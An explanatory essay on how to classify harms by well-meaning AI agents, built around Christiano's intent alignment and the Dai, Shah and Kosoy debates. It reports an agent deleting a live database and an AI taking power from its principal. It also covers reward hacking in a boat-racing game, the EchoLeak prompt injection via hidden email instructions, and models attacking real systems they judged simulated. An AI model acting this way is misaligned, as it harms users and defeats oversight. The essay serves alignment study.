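# Honest mistakes, misunderstandings and moral errors by well-meaning AI, and how to classify them

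## What it means to call an AI well-meaning

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for people using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. Agents sometimes cause harm because a person told them to do something harmful, or perhaps because training left them with aims their makers did not choose. They can also cause harm while trying to do what someone asked, if they misread the request, act on a false belief, guess wrongly at what the person would have wanted, or make a poor moral judgment. AI safety researchers disagree about how to classify these last failures, and in particular whether to call them "misalignment", the field's general word for an AI whose goals differ from the ones people meant it to have.

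### Trying and succeeding

The principal is the person or body on whose behalf an AI acts. This is often the user, but other parties may also have a claim. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of developers who build products on the models, then those of users. In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023), the philosopher Leonard Dung treats the designers as the people an AI should be aligned with. A book-length study, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), adds society at large, so an assistant that serves its user while harming society also counts as misaligned. The choice of principal alone can determine how a case is classified. For example, an AI that writes a student's exam essay does what the user wants but may do what the developer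 forbids.

An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants, whether or not it succeeds. Dung gives the example of a crude chess program that loses to mediocre opponents, although its designer wants it to play well. Dung does not call the program misaligned, because it is trying to win and is merely bad at chess. An AI, like a person, could also do what someone wants only because that person has power over it, so good behaviour does not prove alignment. The motive-competence split separates failures in what an AI is trying to do from failures in how well it does it.

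Dung's notion of goals, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, lets us say that a machine is "trying" to do something without treating it as human. A system has a goal in this sense when attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. Such a system typically moves towards the same state from many starting points and returns to it after a disturbance. Calling an AI well-meaning in this sense describes a pattern in its behaviour and leaves open whether it has feelings or good character.

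Dung describes several signs that an AI's failure comes from a bad motive rather than a lack of skill. His clearest case is an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The agent found that it could score more points by circling in one spot and hitting the same targets than by finishing the race. Finishing would have been easier, so lack of skill cannot explain the failure. A weaker agent might have missed the trick and raced properly, and Dung treats it as a sign of misalignment when greater capability makes behaviour worse. He sees a further sign when a small change to a language model's prompt, such as a request to think step by step, produces the right answer, because this shows that the model already had the ability and was not using it.

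This last piece of evidence seems to me much weaker for misunderstandings.

 

Rewording a vague request nearly always improves the result, but this doesn't show that the AI wasn't trying before. Improvement suggests a lack of effort only when the new wording adds encouragement and no information, whereas rewording after a misunderstanding supplies information that was missing.

### Wanting "whatever she wants"

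A report of what somebody wants can be read in two ways, which philosophers call de dicto and de re. Suppose Maria sets out to buy the novel her book club is reading next. She thinks it is *Middlemarch*, but the club has chosen *Emma*, and she comes home with *Middlemarch*. Maria wanted to buy the club's novel de dicto ("about what is said"), because she wanted whichever book the club was reading. But she didn't want to buy it de re ("about the thing"), because the club's novel was *Emma* and she had no wish to buy that particular book.

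Both answers are correct, but the difference between them shows when somebody corrects her. Maria exchanges her copy if she wanted the club's book de dicto, and keeps it if she simply wanted *Middlemarch*.

An AI can want to do whatever its principal wants and still, by mistake, work hard at something the principal does not want. One influential definition of alignment requires only this general desire, called the de dicto desire, so an AI that makes such an honest mistake still counts as aligned. On a de re reading, the AI must want the particular things its principal wants, so the same mistake makes it misaligned.

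### Four things to be wrong about

An AI with the right de dicto desire can be wrong about the facts, as when it pays an invoice into an account that the supplier closed last month. It can be wrong about the meaning of an instruction. OpenAI gives the example of a user who writes "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It can be wrong about the principal's preferences, as when it books the cheapest flight, at five in the morning, for a traveller who would gladly have paid more to leave later. And it can be wrong about what is morally right. For example, a clinic might ask an AI to order its waiting list fairly, and the AI might put everyone who has missed an appointment at the bottom, judging this fair even though it knows that most of them were too ill to travel.

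An honest mistake is a harmful act that follows from a false belief, provided the AI did not form that belief to excuse the act. This condition excludes biased (or motivated) reasoning, in which an agent reads evidence selectively to favour what it is already doing. A misunderstanding is a false belief about what an instruction means or what the principal wants, as in the desktop and flight cases. The clinic case is a moral error, which is a false or unjustified judgment about what is right.

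An AI can fail without believing anything false. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts an agent's errors by the stage at which they occur: observation, understanding, decision-making or execution. In its example, a coding assistant adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, fail to grasp that subscriptions need recurring billing, choose a less secure form for card details, or leave out error handling while writing the code. The last error could be a slip by an agent that knew the site needed error handling.

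### Five readings of "what the principal wants"

Intent alignment depends on the phrase "what the principal wants", which has several meanings. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values as possible targets for alignment. Researchers often confuse these targets, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Aligning an AI with values also raises the question of whose morality it should follow. The other targets all concern the principal, but a single act can satisfy some of them and not others.

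*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such an act. An online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and its owner tells a coding agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The agent adds one, but the shop's logs show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the confirmation has been lost, so the new module charges customers twice. The table applies Gabriel's targets to this case, with definitions that largely follow *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024).

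| Target | The AI does what... | Verdict on the retry module |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the principal tells it to do | Success: the module pays again, as the owner asked |
| Intentions | the principal means it to do | Unclear: the owner meant to rescue failed payments, and most had not failed |
| Revealed preferences | the principal's behaviour shows they prefer | Depends on the owner's record, such as past refunds of double charges |
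| Informed preferences | the principal would want if rational and informed | Failure: an owner who had read the logs would want one charge per order |
| Interests | is good for the principal | Failure: the shop faces refunds and angry customers |

The agent misunderstood its principal on some readings but served the principal correctly on another. It also missed a fact about the world that the owner had missed too.

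Cases like this seem to be common. Liu and colleagues examined 100 records of people working with coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added afterwards, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project. It would be odd to blame an agent for missing the other 48%, which it could not have inferred.

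The same researchers define the problem formally. A task has a set of true requirements, *R* = {*r*₁, ..., *r*ₙ}, and each *r*ᵢ equals 1 if the finished work meets it and 0 if not. The outcome is the product of all the *r*ᵢ, so one missed requirement brings the score to zero. The instruction expresses only the user's partial understanding of *R*, and an agent that works only from this understanding is executing the instruction literally. They call an agent "outcome aligned" if it meets all of *R* while the user's understanding is still incomplete.

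Liu and colleagues then built 64 software and research tasks in which the opening instruction was incomplete but the project contained evidence for every missing requirement. Eight frontier models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. Most failures came from poor use of evidence. For instance, agents never opened the record that would have settled the question, or they fixed the reported instance but missed the general rule. Liu and colleagues call the missing quality both a form of alignment and an ability that future models should develop. If motive and competence are classified separately, it would fall under competence, despite its name.

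Much of the research literature does not specify its alignment target. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites Smart and colleagues' review of 94 papers on value alignment, of which 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. Preferences are an unreliable substitute because people click on things that do them no good, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* points out, and their preferences may rest on false information or have adapted to bad circumstances.

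### Why the label matters

The label on a failure affects who has the duty to prevent it from happening again. In the case of the deleted desktop, the company that trained the model could train it to ask before it deletes anything. The business that deployed it could supply better information, such as a list of the files the user opened this week. The maker of the file tool could change the environment so that deleted files go to a recycle bin. The user could rewrite the instruction as "sort my files into folders". Any of these might work, but calling the event misalignment suggests that the trainer should fix it, while calling it a vague request suggests that the user should.

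OpenAI ties its own labels to remedies. In the October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* it lists three kinds of risk: misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. It puts the desktop case under misaligned goals, together with cases where a third party tricks the assistant, and prescribes clarifying questions and attention to what the user intends. For execution errors, such as a wrong medication dose, the remedies include checking facts and expressing uncertainty. A definition that looks only at whether the AI was trying to help would move the desktop case out of misalignment altogether. (OpenAI announced a later revision of the document in its *Model Release Notes* (2026).)

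Ezell and colleagues are less strict about how to classify a failure. They divide causes into system factors such as training, contextual factors such as the task and the tools, and the agent's own errors, and they accept that a cause may fit two categories. For example, if a reward signal encodes the wrong goal, developers can redesign the signal or communicate the task better. Ezell and colleagues would choose whichever category best helps people find a fix. That is sensible advice for an engineer, but it will not settle a dispute between a trainer and a deployer who each think the other should fix the problem.

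### What a classification rule has to do

A classification rule is a stated test that assigns a failure to a category such as misalignment or mistake. Howard and Longstaff (1998) addressed a similar problem in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*. They wanted categories that do not overlap, together cover every possibility, and are clear, repeatable, acceptable to the field and useful. They found that simple lists of attack types failed, partly because a virus may contain a logic bomb and so belong under both headings. They also expected any satisfactory scheme to fall short on some of these criteria.

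Four tests seem most important for a rule that classifies failures by well-meaning AI. The rule should cover every case and give each one a single classification, which is difficult when an event such as the double charge contains several errors at once. It should also work with evidence that investigators can obtain, and the classification should not change when somebody merely describes the same failure differently.

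Any rule that depends on motives is hard to apply because evidence of motives is hard to get. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) considers an agent whose job is to free disk space and which deletes a company's live database. The failure is "capability misuse" if the agent was still trying to free space, and "task drift" if it had taken destroying data as its objective. The command is identical in both cases, so to tell them apart an investigator needs the kinds of record that Ezell and colleagues list: logs of the agent's inputs, actions and written reasoning, documentation of the system, and details of its tools. Even then, the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

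Outsiders often have much less evidence. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let attackers extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Copilot made an honest mistake only if it failed to recognise the hidden commands as malicious. Working from public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether that had happened or whether Copilot had recognised the commands as malicious and complied anyway.

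The redescription test is harder to apply than it looks, because the truth of a report about someone's beliefs or desires can depend on its wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* includes W. V. Quine's example of a man called Ralph. Ralph has seen somebody sneaking about at night in a trench coat and believes that this person is a spy. He also knows the mayor, whom he considers a respected citizen and not a spy. "Ralph believes the man in the trench coat is a spy" is true, but "Ralph believes the mayor is a spy" seems false, even though the mayor is the man in the trench coat.

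The retry module has the same structure. It is true that the agent was trying to pay for the order again, but false that it was trying to charge the customer twice, even though paying again for an order already paid is charging the customer twice. A verdict may properly change in light of new facts, such as a log entry showing that the agent had read the payment records before it wrote the module, but it should not change just because the same action is described differently. A rule that depends on what an AI was trying to do must therefore specify which description of the action to use.

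## The assistant who buys apples when you wanted oranges

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, proposed that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants, under that description (de dicto). By this definition, he counts an assistant as aligned when it goes to buy apples because it believes its principal likes them, even though the principal prefers oranges.

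On the de re reading, the assistant would be misaligned, because it is trying to buy apples and its principal doesn't want them. Christiano considers only its general aim, so the assistant can count as aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants. An aligned assistant goes back to the shop for oranges once somebody corrects it.

### What the definition exempts

Christiano lists four ways a human assistant who tries as hard as possible can still get things wrong. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or be wrong about what the principal wants at that moment, for example by buying apples when the principal wanted oranges. They may know too little about the world to foresee a side effect, as when they park the principal's car in a street the council is about to close. They may foresee a side effect without knowing that the principal minds, as when they shop at a store whose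 owner the principal has fallen out with. They may also try to build an aligned AI and build an unaligned one by mistake.

None of these mistakes counts against the assistant's alignment, because Christiano uses the word to describe its motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant that knew everything about its principal would buy the right fruit more often, but it would be no more aligned. He exempts large mistakes too, such as building an unaligned AI, which could be a catastrophe.

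Christiano also doesn't count moral and psychological errors as misalignment. The clinic's AI that put ill patients at the bottom of the waiting list would be aligned if it was trying to order the list as the clinic wanted. Somebody should still correct its idea of fairness, but under his definition that work is part of alignment only so far as it helps get the AI to try to do what the clinic wants. He sees this as a critical difference from several other definitions, though he accepts that a broader definition, or the de re reading, would also be defensible.

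If an assistant is too weak to recognise its principal or communicate with them, it may be meaningless to ask whether the two are aligned. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gives the example of a program that recognises handwritten digits. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, Shah thought that probably every system built with deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, was too weak for talk of motivation to make sense.

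That judgement now looks out of date. An essay titled *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) contends that people can now convey to a computer what their words mean and what they actually prefer, which they could not do ten years ago. This seems too sweeping, given how badly the agents that Liu and colleagues tested handled incomplete instructions. But an agent that searches a project for its owner's unstated requirements, even if it searches poorly, does far more than recognise digits, so it makes sense to ask what it is trying to do.

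### The assistant who doesn't ask

The assistant could have asked which fruit its principal wanted. Christiano says an aligned assistant also tries to do what its principal wants when deciding whether to ask, so it considers how important the choice is, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. It may still misjudge when it is acceptable to interrupt, and so fail to ask when it should have, but Christiano considers it aligned even then.

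This exempts even an assistant that is wrong about which fruit to buy, whether to check first, and how its principal feels about assistants who never check. To tell it apart from an assistant that doesn't care, we would need to look at how its behaviour varies. If it guesses about fruit but phones before signing a lease, or starts asking more after a complaint, it is probably trying. If neither the stakes nor complaints change what it does, it is hard to see what "trying" adds to a description of its behaviour.

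Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked Christiano where the exemption stops. Some errors about a person's values must be so severe that nobody would say the AI was trying to do what that person wants, but Dai could not tell from the definition which errors these were. (Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, raised a similar doubt about AIs that infer preferences from behaviour.) Christiano had no formal answer and suspected that there might be no sharp line, but he contrasted two cases. An AI that fails to notice that an action is morally terrible has made a moral error, whereas an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is misaligned, because it knows that people don't want this and keeps the plot secret for that reason.

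Concealment is good evidence of a bad motive, but its absence proves little. For example, the boat-racing agent that circled for points did so in plain view.

### When a misreading is misalignment

Christiano lists mistakes about what the principal wants as outside alignment. But he also writes that the phrase "what H wants", where H is the principal, is even more problematic than "trying", and that clarifying it in a form that could guide an AI's behaviour is part of the alignment problem. If so, some misreadings of a principal ought to count as alignment failures.

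The two remarks are compatible if they concern different errors. The assistant who buys apples understands what it is for somebody to want something, but has a false belief about which fruit its principal wants. Imagine another assistant, for which "what the principal wants" means whatever gets a five-star rating. It buys apples because the principal has always rated them highly, out of politeness. Telling it that the principal was being polite wouldn't change what it buys, since it is only after the ratings. This assistant has also misread its principal, but it has the wrong target, so Christiano's definition should count it as misaligned.

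Finding that the makers had trained the assistant on ratings would not be enough to show that it was trying to get high ratings. Christiano warns against inferring a system's motives from the objective used to train it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't try to leave as many as they can.

Christiano told Dai that he was using "want" in an idealised sense that is hard to define. Dai had taken him to mean a person's current understanding of what they want, and replied that this misunderstanding was a big part of what had seemed to separate their views. The idealised sense is closer to informed preferences than to instructions, and it changes how the rule applies to the online shop that charged its customers twice. A coding agent that aimed at what the owner wanted in this sense, but never thought to open the payment logs, was aligned and made a mistake.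 An agent that cared only about following the instructions as worded would have written the same module without being aligned.

Sometimes a principal who says "get some fruit" has no preference between apples and oranges until the assistant comes back with one of them. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of behavioural research to point out that people often turn to AI systems before their goals are fully formed. Developers train assistants to follow instructions, which implicitly assumes that users can say clearly what they want, and the assistants then treat a prompt as a complete expression of intent. The paper calls the resulting failures "Fantasia interactions" and treats them as an alignment problem.

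Christiano's rule supports that label for some of these failures. If an assistant equates the prompt with what the person wants, it has the wrong target, much like the assistant that collects ratings. But another assistant might know that people are often undecided and still make the honest mistake of concluding that this person had made up their mind.

### Motivation and competence

The motive-competence split comes from Shah, who restated Christiano's proposal as a way to divide researchers' work into first getting the AI's motives right and then making it competent. At the time, researchers usually divided the work into defining the behaviour people want and then finding a way to produce it. Shah thought this more dangerous, because a powerful system that pursues a slightly wrong definition can do enormous harm, while a well-motivated system that lacks skill will probably do only a little.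 He could also easily imagine a person who was sincerely trying to help him, but not one who could work out the best possible behaviour for achieving his goals. He admitted that the motive-competence split was informal and that researchers had done little work on it.

Dai thought this an excellent explanation but objected that the split moves problems Dai considered crucial and urgent out of "alignment" and into "competence", which implies that they matter less. Dai's examples were helping people to understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. A well-meaning AI might give people new powers faster than their moral judgement could adapt or, while sincerely trying to help, give them moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

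Shah replied that a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. He was less hopeful about manipulation, since defending against it takes a lot of competence, but he thought that problem was further off. Dai answered that helping is much harder than realising one should help, and that an AI cannot tell which actions are high-impact without already knowing a good deal about what people value. Dai's second point seems the strongest in the exchange. Shah expects a well-meaning AI's mistakes to stay small partly because it will know which mistakes would be large, which depends on its competence.

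Dai also doubted that the two halves separate cleanly. Suppose developers build a faithful imitation of a helpful person and give it access to an oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question, and the oracle starts working towards a harmful end as it answers. Shah called this a failure of competence, because the imitation neither wanted nor foresaw the harm. Dai replied that once the oracle is working against people, the system as a whole is no longer trying to do what they want. Shah said he had been thinking only of the imitation. If he had to classify the whole system, he would call it a failure of motivation, mostly because the system had no single motivation. Christiano judged that the combined system is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions.

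So the same event is a failure of competence if we judge the imitation alone and a failure of motive if we judge the pair. The pair may also be aligned at one time and misaligned at another, depending on what the imitation asks. The assistant who accidentally builds an unaligned AI raises the same difficulty. Christiano's definition can give a single verdict in such cases only after somebody has decided what counts as part of the system.

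### The quarrel over the word

Christiano conceded to Dai that it is bad to use a definition to promote or demote research, and that he should not have defended his narrow definition by calling the problems outside it "much less urgent". Elsewhere in the discussion, he considered softening the passage but decided that it basically expressed what he meant. He still wanted a name for the problem of motives, so that people could discuss it separately and compare it with other problems.

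Christiano based his belief that the problem was urgent on estimates. In an interview with Filan (2021), he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. In the earlier discussion, he thought that work on how society's values change was perhaps a tenth as cost-effective as work on motives. Dai thought the two risks were comparable, but estimated that about twenty researchers were then working full-time on motives and none on the corruption of human values by well-meaning AI. On those numbers, Dai argued, even a risk one-tenth the size would justify at least two researchers. Christiano was happy with that ratio.

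Dai's other complaint was that "alignment" already had a broader meaning, associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the safety of advanced AI. In *AI alignment*, a page for the website Arbital, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) described the problem as creating AI systems "such that running them is a good idea". In the page's current version, he defines alignment as the whole research topic of developing advanced AI that produces good outcomes in the real world, including questions such as how quickly an AI's abilities might grow. He rejects any division between building an advanced AI and getting good outcomes from it, arguing that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for making bridges that stay up.

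Dai believed that this usage came first, and the Arbital page does predate Christiano's definition by three years. But MIRI's usage was mixed. Christiano pointed to a passage in which MIRI called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which he considered close to his own meaning. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the text of a 2017 talk, is about aligning AI with its operators' goals and pointing it in useful directions, which also fits the narrow sense. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee who disliked Christiano's earlier term, "AI control", had suggested the word "alignment" to him.

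The broad usage doesn't help much to classify failures. It defines a field of research, and Christiano complained that the field would include teaching an AI enough physics to avoid a catastrophic experiment. Dai would have limited it to problems that AI makes much worse or that AI design might best solve, but that still groups motives with mistakes. The bridge comparison doesn't remove the need to separate them either, because even if engineers have no theory of bridge safety, they want to know whether the steel or the drawings were at fault after a collapse.

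Dai worried that readers who knew the broad sense of "alignment" would mistake optimism about Christiano's project for optimism about the whole problem. Dai suggested keeping "alignment" for the broad field and using Shah's word, "motivation", for the narrow problem. Christiano thought "AI motivation" would sound too human, and said that most people already used "alignment" narrowly. He proposed "beneficial AI" for the broad field. For his own work, he offered to say "de dicto value alignment" where precision mattered, because people had traditionally understood "value alignment" de re. The assistant who buys apples has de dicto but not de re value alignment.

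Dai said that using the phrase consistently would remove most of the worry. But Christiano was using a shorter name, "intent alignment", by the time Filan interviewed him, and that name doesn't state the de dicto reading.

### What to repair

If the assistant that buys apples is aligned, its makers have no reason to work on its motives. It needs more knowledge of its principal's tastes and a better ability to judge when to ask. These improvements would not fix the assistant that collects ratings, because learning more about its principal would make it better at getting five stars. Someone would have to change its goal. This difference suggests a rough check on the classification, since an honest mistake should become less likely as the AI learns more about the person it serves.

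Christiano's rule determines what kind of repair to make, but not who must make it. The principal can mention that they prefer oranges, and the business that deployed the assistant can give it last month's receipts. The company that trained the model may still have the most to do, because a model learns largely through training to infer a preference from receipts and to notice when they are inconclusive.

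## An AI that learns the wrong preferences from its principal

Some AIs that learn from their principal's behaviour fail this check, because each new observation makes them more confident in the same false conclusion. It is hard to say whether such an AI is trying to help and failing, or trying to do something else.

### Working out what somebody wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers write a reward function, which scores each outcome, and a program learns by trial and error to get high scores. If they write the wrong function, the program may learn something they didn't intend, such as steering a boat in circles to collect points. An IRL program instead searches for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. *Learning the Preferences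 of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that this is useful because writing the function by hand can be extremely hard when the task is complex.

The program also needs a model of how the person chooses. When a chess player gives away her queen, she has probably blundered, but a program that assumed she never blunders would conclude that she wanted to lose it. Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Such people usually pick what they prefer and make fewer mistakes when the options differ more in reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) makes this assumption about the people who show a robot how to do a task.

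Suppose Tom wants to give up smoking but still smokes on 80% of his work breaks. An AI that does his shopping has a record of the breaks, and uses it to decide whether to buy cigarettes. If *s* is the reward of smoking for Tom and *n* is the reward of not smoking, the noisily rational model gives

*P*(smoke) = exp(*βs*) / [exp(*βs*) + exp(*βn*)]

where the rationality parameter *β* measures how reliably Tom picks what he prefers. Dividing this by the probability of not smoking and taking logarithms gives *β*(*s* − *n*) = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If the AI assumes that *β* is 1, it infers that Tom prefers smoking by 1.39, and it buys the cigarettes.

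But the AI can infer only the product of *β* and Tom's preference from the record. If it assumed that Tom was anti-rational, with a *β* of −1, it would conclude that he prefers *not* smoking by 1.39. Hardly anyone is anti-rational, but the sign also reverses under the more ordinary assumption that craving adds 3 to the pull of a cigarette without making Tom want it any more. His preference for smoking is then 1.39 − 3, or −1.61.

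| How the AI assumes Tom chooses | Inferred preference for smoking |
|---|---|
| Noisily rational, *β* = 1 | +1.39 |
| Noisily rational, *β* = 2 | +0.69 |
| Anti-rational, *β* = −1 | −1.39 |
| Noisily rational, *β* = 1, with a craving worth 3 | −1.61 |

Every row predicts that Tom will smoke on exactly 80% of his breaks, so the AI can't find out which row is right by watching more breaks. It only becomes surer of whichever row it started with. After 100 breaks, an AI that uses the first row would put Tom's preference between about 0.9 and 1.9, with 95% confidence. After 10,000 breaks, that range would narrow to between 1.34 and 1.44, and the AI would be almost certain that Tom would rather smoke.

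People often fail to do things that they want to do and could do, and their failure doesn't show that they wanted to fail. So the fact that Tom smokes doesn't show that the AI is right, though somebody who takes revealed preferences as the target of alignment might say it does.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI can't reliably identify a person's preferences by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour, as scientists usually do when several explanations fit the same data. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and weaknesses. An AI that watches the person has to infer both the reward function and the planner from the behaviour.

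Their first theorem is that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour. An AI that acts on its guess can therefore have high regret, which is the difference in value between the best possible course of action and the one it took. Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function the person might have for which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

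Armstrong and Mindermann then add a preference for simple explanations, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce them. Some absurd explanations are among the shortest. In one, Tom wants nothing at all and simply behaves as he does. In another, he is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what he does. In a third, he hates everything he does and always picks the worst option. A programmer who already had a full description of Tom's behaviour could write any of these explanations in a few extra lines.

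We can't even determine whether Tom wants something or wants to avoid it by favouring simpler accounts of his behaviour. If we reverse all his preferences in the true account and make his planner pursue the opposite of what he prefers, the two reversals cancel out and the behaviour is the same. The new account is only a couple of minus signs longer.

They argue, but do not prove, that the true account of a person is more complicated than the absurd ones. For example, psychologists have found that people will pay more or less for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number. A realistic planner would have to include the exact size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result also depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the true account of Tom is the shortest. But they assume that the AI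 already knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing the person for longer or in more varied situations would not help.

People often agree when they judge what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that nobody could derive these from observation alone. Even to learn from asking Tom, the AI must assume that people usually mean what they say. Tom's statement that he wants to quit is itself behaviour, and an anti-rational Tom might say the opposite of what he wants. Language models presumably pick up many such assumptions from text in which people explain one another's conduct, but a developer still has to decide how far to trust those explanations.

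This makes the error hard to classify as a failure of either motive or competence. Tom's AI appears, from its design, to want to serve him, so its motive looks fine. Its reasoning is also fine, and a far more intelligent AI with the same assumption about how Tom chooses would buy the same cigarettes.

### How much better models of people help

According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can either assume a model of how people choose or learn one from data. The paper takes the second approach, and also reviews results on the risks of the first. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found that when the assumed model is wrong, the inferred reward function is almost always wrong too. When people choose from a continuous range, as a driver does when turning a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily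 large error in the inferred rewards.

Many researchers have tried to make the model of the person more realistic. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains apparently irrational behaviour by imperfect memory, though it says the memory model in its experiments is probably too simple for realistic agents. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) concerns limits on how far ahead people look. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that earlier work on human error generally assumed that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. That would be a poor assumption about someone learning to live without cigarettes. Each improvement deals with only one or two of many human limitations.

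An AI could sometimes notice that its model of its principal is wrong. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated 100 drives by a driver with limited attention, then looked for the rewards, randomness and impatience that would best explain the drives if the driver had noticed everything. Even the best combination could not capture how the driver behaved. An AI that found such a poor fit would have reason to doubt its assumptions, and if it carried on anyway, its mistake would look less honest.

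Tom's AI is wrong about what he wants, but it gets no such warning because it is right about everything it can check. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) defines an agent's model as misspecified if the process that generates its data lies outside the range of possibilities it considers, so in practice even its best hypothesis leaves some mismatch with the data. The noisily rational model of Tom's breaks would not count as misspecified under this definition, because its prediction of 80% matches the observed 80%.

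### Where error ends

Vanessa Kosoy raised this kind of case with Rohin Shah as an objection to intent alignment. An IRL system with inadequate assumptions about human behaviour might infer an entirely wrong reward function. Someone could still call it intent-aligned, because it is trying to do what the user wants and is merely wrong about what that is. Kosoy asked how to distinguish being wrong about what the user wants from optimising something completely unrelated to it.

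Shah answered that the system, as Kosoy described it, was not intent-aligned, though he could see that the case was fuzzy. Kosoy thought the fuzziness was the problem, because the verdict seems to depend partly on how people interpret an algorithm, and not only on the algorithm itself. Two engineers looking at the same code could disagree about whether Tom's AI is pursuing what Tom wants under a false belief about him or pursuing a number it calculates from his break record. Shah accepted that the verdict needs an interpretation, but expected most cases to be fairly clear to someone who knew all the facts.

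Wei Dai asked Paul Christiano where the exemption for mistakes stops, giving the example of an AI whose designer has written an algorithm to infer what the user wants. The algorithm generally works well, but fails to infer that the user objects to "mindcrime", such as running a simulation so detailed that the simulated people suffer. Dai thought the difficulty was that errors about values vary in many ways and by many degrees.

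We can easily build such a series for Tom. One AI slightly underestimates how much he wants to quit. Another thinks he doesn't care either way, and a third thinks he would rather smoke. A fourth focuses on the length of his breaks and buys whatever makes them longer. The first is plainly mistaken about Tom and the fourth hardly seems to be concerned with his wants at all, but no step in the series obviously separates the two kinds of case.

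Dai suggested a formal measure by which an AI is *X*% aligned if, given unlimited computing power, it would achieve *X*% of the greatest value physically possible. Christiano objected that this describes only the AI's behavior with unlimited computing power, and that it leaves out errors caused by an imperfect model of people, which matter in practice. He is right about an AI that errs because it has too little time to think. But unlimited computing power would not correct an AI committed to the wrong model of how Tom chooses, so that error would still lower its score on Dai's measure.

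### A well-meaning AI that thinks it is in a simulation

Kosoy also described an AI that makes a catastrophic plan because it is wrong about where it is, rather than about its principal. The AI, Alpha, sincerely tries to serve its user. A malicious superintelligence, Beta, simulates Alpha's situation, and Alpha comes to believe that it is probably inside one of Beta's simulations. In the simulated world, the user would approve of a certain irreversible action. Alpha takes the action, but it is in the real world, where the result is a disaster for the user and a success for Beta.

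Alpha fits the definition of intent alignment throughout. Kosoy argues that a well-intentioned mistake can be a sophisticated plan, skilfully carried out, so it need not look like a blunder.

Shah agreed that this was possible in theory but saw no argument that it was likely. He suggested that the first very capable AIs might not think about simulations at all, or that it might be impossible to construct such a convincing hypothesis. Kosoy thought that even an unlikely risk could be urgent if the harm was great enough and a solution would take a long time. The belief now seems less far-fetched. In 2026, some of Anthropic's Claude models attacked real systems after calling them simulated, although no Beta had given them the idea.

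### Whether corrigibility is a second condition

Shah also replied that Kosoy's scenario would be especially surprising if developers were training the AI to be corrigible. A corrigible AI lets its principal oversee it, correct it and switch it off, and doesn't try to get around these controls. Shah argued that if Alpha could predict that the user would refuse the irreversible action, then it was not corrigible, and it would be rather hard to call it intent-aligned either. He thought it especially clear that the IRL system with the wrong reward function was not corrigible.

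Kosoy took this as a concession that good motives are not enough and that an AI also needs corrigibility. Alpha might also be unable to predict a refusal because it thinks it is dealing with the simulated user, who would say yes. Even the real user might say yes if somebody had manipulated them and Alpha's belief in the simulation had weakened its safeguards against manipulation.

Christiano treats alignment and corrigibility as distinct. In his discussion with Dai, he imagined an AI that works from an indirect definition of its principal's long-term values and pursues them effectively. It would probably take power from the principal in the short term to expand faster and keep the principal safer. Christiano called this AI aligned but not corrigible. His intuition was that corrigibility implies alignment, but not the reverse.

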